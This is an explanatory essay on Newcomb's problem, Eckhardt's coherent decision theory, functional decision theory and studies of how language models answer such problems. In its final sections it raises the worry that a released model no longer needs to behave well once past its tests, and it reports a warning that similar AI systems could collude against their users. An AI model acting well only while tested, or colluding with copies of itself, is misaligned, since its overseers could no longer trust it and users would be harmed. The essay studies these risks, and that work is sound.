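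Eckhardt claims that the three decision theories differ in what they randomise. If we pick players at random and compare the results of those who chose each way, we get the conditional probabilities of the evidential theory. If a random device makes the choice and the predictor cannot foresee the result, only causal links remain. Random advisers break the links that run through a player's character, but Eckhardt assumes they leave the predictor's foresight intact. The table gives p + q for each case, using the illustrative figures above for Solomon and the tribes.

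| | Random players (evidential) | Random advisers (coherent) | Random choices (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Solomon | 1.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-tribe prisoner's dilemma | 1.64 | 1 | 1 |

### Where a causal theorist can object

The alignment principle compares only rounds on which you make the same choice in both games, but a causal theorist wants to know what the other choice would have paid. Suppose you take one box and win $1,000,000 in each game. In Newcomb's game, taking both would have paid $1,001,000, since the million was already there. In the clerk's game, taking both would have paid $1,000, since the clerk would have seen your choice and left the box empty. A causal theorist therefore has good reason to play the two games differently, even though their records are identical.

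The clerk's mistakes also raise a problem. Suppose the clerk knows the forecast and always makes a mistake when the predictor did. If the forecast was one box and you take one, the clerk correctly fills the box. If the forecast was one box and you take both, the predictor was wrong, so the clerk must also make a mistake and fill it. The clerk therefore fills the box whenever the forecast was one box, whatever you choose, so a causal theorist would take both boxes in this game as well.

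If instead the clerk will make mistakes on certain rounds whatever you choose, then your choice affects the contents, and a causal theorist takes one box. But the predictor's mistakes may not stay on the same rounds if you choose differently. If you change your mind and the forecast stays the same, a correct forecast becomes a mistake, and the games no longer match.

The clerk acts after you do, but this makes little difference. In *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*, Wolpert and Benford (2013) argue that the paradox is unchanged if the "prediction" comes after the choice. They trace the conflict to two different assumptions about how choice and prediction are probabilistically related.

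Eckhardt could insist that a predictor who is right would also have been right if you had chosen differently. The forecast would then have changed with your choice, and the games would stay aligned. But causal theorists deny this. When they imagine a different choice, they keep the forecast the same and let the predictor be wrong. The alignment argument is convincing only if you already think the predictor's accuracy should stay the same instead.

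The result also depends on when the advisers are assigned and what the predictor knows about them. If you get your adviser before the forecast, and the predictor learns the advice, the advice causes both the forecast and your choice. A causal theorist can agree that a one-box adviser is good to have, because having one helps to put the million in the box. But it does not follow that you should take one box after the predictor has filled it, if you are free to ignore the advice. If you get your adviser after the forecast, a predictor who has studied only your character will do no better than chance. The sum then falls to 1, and Eckhardt's own test favours two boxes. The sum stays at 1.8 only if the predictor can foresee the random assignment, an assumption that is not part of Newcomb's original problem.

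Greene makes a similar distinction by asking what an experiment on Newcomb's problem would vary. If it varies the act and holds fixed causally independent factors, such as the contents of the box, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If it varies the player's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. Eckhardt's experiment is close to the second kind, with advisers in place of theories. The two experiments correctly answer different questions, so the dispute is over which question a player should ask.

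Häggström's word "controvertible" fits this solution well, since a causal theorist can reject the alignment principle without contradiction. The arithmetic in the test of 1.001 is sound, but it does not establish which success rates to use.

### Another argument from coherence

Viger and colleagues also appeal to coherence to defend one-boxing, but by coherence they mean that a rational person's beliefs, intentions and choices fit together over time. In their game-show version, a predictor called Cassandra interviews the contestants before the show and is right 99% of the time. They argue that if this record is not luck, the contestants must give some sign of what they will do, even if they change their minds several times afterwards. If so, a contestant's psychology causes both the forecast and the choice.

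Eckhardt compares the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the shot. But a golfer who plans to stop the swing at contact will hit the ball badly, because the parts of a swing are not independent. In the same way, a contestant who plans to take both boxes at the last moment will already have revealed that plan to Cassandra.

The comparison explains why the kind of person who takes one box makes more money, and a causal theorist can accept that. But if a golfer has hit the ball well and then manages to stop the swing, the ball still flies straight. Likewise, a contestant who somehow surprises Cassandra by taking both boxes still gets $1,001,000.

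Viger and colleagues reply that we should not imagine a different choice while keeping the past the same. They argue that a committed one-boxer could take both boxes only by suddenly breaking with their own psychology, which would make the choice irrational. They add that if the forecast did not change too, Cassandra would be wrong, contrary to her record. The second point is weak, because a 99% record allows for mistakes, and the causal theorist is only imagining one more. The first is stronger, but it makes rationality depend on consistency with one's earlier self, and someone with $1,000 in front of them may reasonably ask why that consistency should matter.

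Viger and colleagues' argument also conflicts with Eckhardt's. They imagine a contestant who falls ill just before the show and sends a friend whom Cassandra has never interviewed. The friend, they say, should take both boxes, because nothing links the friend's choice to the forecast. A player who gets a random adviser after the interview is in much the same position, since the choice no longer comes from the psychology that Cassandra studied. Viger and colleagues favor taking one box because the player's psychology is a common cause of the forecast and the choice, whereas Eckhardt introduced advisers to remove common causes of this kind.

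The Solomon example shows why Eckhardt wanted to remove them. A king's personality is a common cause of his acts and his fate, yet abstaining does not help him keep his throne. Viger and colleagues could answer that Cassandra responds to the contestant's whole decision process, while the rebels respond only to the king's bearing. That is a real difference, but it means that a common cause alone does not justify one-boxing.

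## Open boxes, copies and the decision theories of AI alignment

In Newcomb's problem, you choose without knowing whether the opaque box contains the million dollars. Eckhardt (2013), in *The Open Box Game*, keeps the rest of the problem but lets you see into that box before you choose. The predictor has put the million in it only if he predicted that you would take that box alone.

Since your choice can now depend on what you see, there are four strategies instead of two.

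| Strategy | Payoff if the box is full | Payoff if the box is empty | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | Only if the box is full |
| Always take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Only if the box is empty |
| Follow the forecast: one if full, two if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Always |
| Defy the forecast: two if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | Never |

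Eckhardt gives a record of 60 rounds in which one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $21,000.

| Choice | Rounds with a full box | Rounds with an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 9 | 1 | $900,000 |
| Two boxes | 1 | 49 | $21,000 |

Before looking, an evidential theorist compares the average payoffs of the two choices and plans to take one box. Once the theorist has seen inside that box, the choice gives no further evidence about its contents. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty, so the evidential theorist drops the plan and takes both, as a causal theorist would have done all along. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty.

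Under Eckhardt's coherent decision theory, you keep to the plan. He accepts that it is reasonable to change a strategy when you learn something new, but he argues that seeing the box gives you no information that you had not already taken into account when choosing the strategy. You knew you would see either a full box or an empty one, and you decided what to do in each case.

The 60 rounds are weaker evidence for one-boxing than they look, because in this game what players see in the box can influence their choice. Suppose 58 players follow the forecast. A predictor with no foresight could fill nine of their boxes at random, leave the other 49 empty and be right about all 58. If the other two players defied the forecast, one with a full box and one with an empty box, the record would be the same. Eckhardt solves this problem by randomly assigning advisers to players. If your adviser says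 to take one box whatever you see, the contents no longer affect your choice, so any remaining link must come from the predictor's foresight. As in the original problem, Eckhardt has to assume that the predictor can foresee what advised players will do.

The plan is hardest to keep when the box is empty, because you then give up $1,000 and get nothing. Following the forecast avoids that loss, but whether it is a better strategy depends on how the predictor decides to fill the box. Suppose the predictor fills it for anyone expected to take one box on seeing the million, and is right about such people 90% of the time. Following the forecast then earns an average of $900,100, which is $100 more than always taking one box. But if the predictor fills the box only for people expected to take one box whatever they see, someone who follows the forecast counts as a two-boxer and, at the 2% error rate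 for two-boxers in Eckhardt's record, averages only $20,980.

Others had described the Open Box game before Eckhardt, who presents it as new. A commenter on Häggström's blog pointed out that Gary Drescher discusses it in *Good and Real* (2006). In 1978, Gibbard and Harper considered a similar case in which the player learns what is in the closed box before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars as well.

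### The collider card experiment

Eckhardt's next puzzle comes from the physicists Holger Bech Nielsen, who also devised a version of the doomsday argument, and Masao Ninomiya. They speculated that the future might influence the past and prevent machines from producing large numbers of Higgs particles. If so, the Large Hadron Collider would fail somehow. They proposed drawing a card from an enormous deck before running the collider. Almost all the cards would allow normal operation, but a very few would carry instructions to restrict the collider or shut it down. Drawing one of these would be evidence of influence from the future, and following its instructions might prevent a more expensive failure.

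Eckhardt treats this as the Open Box game with an infallible predictor. The physicists see the card before they act, just as the player sees the box, and a shutdown card can prevent the failure only if they would obey it. They must therefore stick to their plan after the draw, when they may be tempted to ignore the card and run a machine that cost billions. An infallible predictor also rules out players who would defy the forecast, because no forecast about them could be right. The collider ran without the card game, and physicists there announced the discovery of the Higgs particle in July 2012, two months before Eckhardt's book came out.

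### Updateless and functional decision theory

People who write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, have developed decision theories under which an agent also keeps to its plan. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. An agent following this theory chooses a policy that states what to do after each possible observation. It judges policies by the probabilities it had before observing anything, so seeing inside the box gives it no reason to switch.

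Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a related theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place, for example in your head and in a predictor's model of you. On their theory, you should choose as if you were fixing the output in all these places at once. In Newcomb's problem, if your procedure outputs "one box", it does so in the predictor's model too, so the predictor fills the box.

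Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their theory does better than causal theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential theory in the smoking lesion problem, where a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Like King Solomon's affair, smoking is evidence of a bad condition that you cannot change, and Eckhardt and functional theorists agree that you may as well smoke.

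They also claim that functional theory beats both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if the driver predicts that you will pay on arrival. Once in town, causal and evidential theorists both keep their money, because paying would gain them nothing. A good predictor would therefore leave them in the desert. The problem has much the same structure as the Open Box game, since being in town is like seeing a full box, and people who pay are more likely to get there.

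Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopedia entry by alignment writers, likewise uses the open-box version as a case against evidential theory. It groups functional theory and its relatives as "logical decision theories". The entry also suggests a predictor who can foresee the result of a coin toss. Such a predictor could also foresee Eckhardt's random assignment of advisers, which would justify the assumption he needs. But the link between choice and contents would then hold even when a coin makes the choice, so Eckhardt could no longer use random choices to isolate causal links.

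The theories differ in how they establish that the forecast depends on the choice. Eckhardt's advisers describe an experiment that someone could in principle run. To use functional theory, an agent needs to know which facts about the world would be different if a procedure had a different output, although that output is as fixed as the answer to a sum. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could find this out, and an explanation would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. Eckhardt's approach avoids this serious gap in functional theory.

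Alignment writers have paid little attention to Eckhardt's coherent decision theory. A commenter on LessWrong mentioned it in 2013 and complained that it has the same initials as causal decision theory. Arbital's entry covers the evidential, causal and logical theories but not Eckhardt's.

### Playing against a copy

Eckhardt and functional decision theorists disagree about what to do when the other player is an exact copy of you. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, a functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 because the copy runs the same procedure and will leave it too. Both then receive $1,000,000, whereas two causal decision theorists would receive $1,000 each.

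To cooperate with your copy, you have to stick to your policy and also treat the copy's policy as a logical consequence of your own. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that in an ordinary physical model, the copy's policy does not depend on yours. You could therefore choose a policy of defecting before the game and stick to it.

Eckhardt's advisers remove this link. If you and your copy each get an adviser at random, your adviser's recommendation gives you no information about what the other adviser will recommend. Eckhardt's test therefore favours defecting, as it did for the two tribes.

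Eckhardt also considers a game in which two clones sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If both push, each gets 10. If only one pushes, each gets 100. If neither pushes, each loses 1,000. Let x be the proportion of players who push. On average, a player gets

push: 10x + 100(1 − x) = 100 − 90x

don't push: 100x − 1,000(1 − x) = 1,100x − 1,000.

Pushing is therefore better only when x is below 1,100/1,190, or about 92.4%. Neither recommendation remains best when everybody follows it. If every adviser said to push, a player who ignored the advice would get 100 instead of 10, and if every adviser said not to push, a player who ignored the advice would get 100 instead of losing 1,000.

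For exact clones who always act alike, the calculation is much simpler. They get 10 each if they push and lose 1,000 each if they don't, so a functional theorist pushes. The clones can do better if each has private dice. If they both push with probability x, each can expect

10x² + 200x(1 − x) − 1,000(1 − x)²,

which is highest at about 16.8, when x is again 92.4%. With dice, then, a functional theorist would push exactly as often as Eckhardt's calculation requires. Dice do not settle the disagreement in the prisoner's dilemma, where independently advised players always gain by defecting and players who must act alike always gain by cooperating.

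If both clones get the same adviser, each gains 10 when advised to push and loses 1,000 when advised not to, so the adviser should say "push". In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared adviser should say "cooperate". Eckhardt's method then gives the same answers as functional theory, so the whole disagreement depends on whether we assign advisers to individual players or to pairs. Designers of medical trials face a similar choice when they decide whether to randomise patients individually or by household.

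Eckhardt's treatment of Newcomb's problem makes it hard for him to insist on separate advisers. Suppose the predictor forecasts your choice by running an exact copy of you and seeing what it chooses. For the forecast to stay accurate when you follow an adviser, the copy must get the same advice. Eckhardt assumes the forecast stays accurate, so in effect he gives you and the copy a shared adviser. He would need a reason to give the same two players separate advisers in a prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is that a predictor sets out to match your choice and a clone doesn't, but an exact clone matches it anyway.

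### How language models answer

Exact copies are far more common among AI systems than among people, since a developer can run the same model thousands of times at once. Developers can also predict a model's behaviour by running it in a simulated situation. A developer who releases a model only if tests predict good behaviour is in a similar position to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because once the model is released, it no longer needs to behave well to secure its release. Some alignment researchers therefore want to know which decision theory AI systems follow, and worry that developers might train systems towards causal decision theory without noticing.

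In June 2025, the blogger jacktlab, in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, asked nine language models whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one, although Mistral's model at first declined to answer. Their choice differs from the majority view among philosophers who specialise in decision theory, of whom 73% favour two boxes and 20% favour one. It may instead reflect the view common on LessWrong, where 63% of respondents to a 2013 survey favoured one box and 7% favoured two.

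*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, describes a similar test of seven newer models, which all chose one box too. The author then asked whether they would change their answer if the closed box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box would be worth $990.99 on average and taking both would be worth $1,010.01. Taking one box is worth more only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one. An evidential theorist would switch at 99% accuracy, and so would Eckhardt, so Grok's answer seems to reflect a fixed preference for one-boxing rather than either theory.

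The models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. The author takes this combination of answers as a sign of functional decision theory, but Eckhardt's theory also recommends taking one box in the original problem and smoking. The evidence is also thin, because both bloggers asked each model only a few questions in ordinary chats, and the blogger who ran the 2026 test warns that the wording may have influenced the answers.

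DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a larger set of questions. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test understanding, for example by asking what a given theory recommends in some situation, and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40% on these. The other 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, and are not scored as right or wrong.

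*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models viewed evidential theory more favourably. Oesterheld and others had reported the same trend earlier. Better reasoners may tend to reject causal theory, but the trend could also come from what developers put into the training data.

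Kundu and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to the question that divides Eckhardt from functional theorists. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, collecting ten answers from each model at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. In Kundu and colleagues' mathematical model of this reasoning, any similarity above 50% is enough to support cooperation.

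The other three models behaved differently. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, and tended to explain that it had no control over the other player's decision. A causal theorist would give the same answer, as would Eckhardt's separate advisers. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at higher similarities.

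The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest rather than kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level, while the total payoff to both players hardly came up. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the answers.

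But the models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. In one version, the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how the other player will choose. No decision theory discussed here would recommend cooperating because of such a score. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that the score was noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

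Kundu and colleagues also measured the models' actual similarity by comparing their answers on existing tests, and had them play with those scores. With scores from questions about morality or personality, the models mostly cooperated. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers differed widely, they defected almost every time. The pairs of models were the same, so a developer could change how much they cooperated by choosing a different test. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar AI systems could collude against their users, so more cooperation would not always be welcome.
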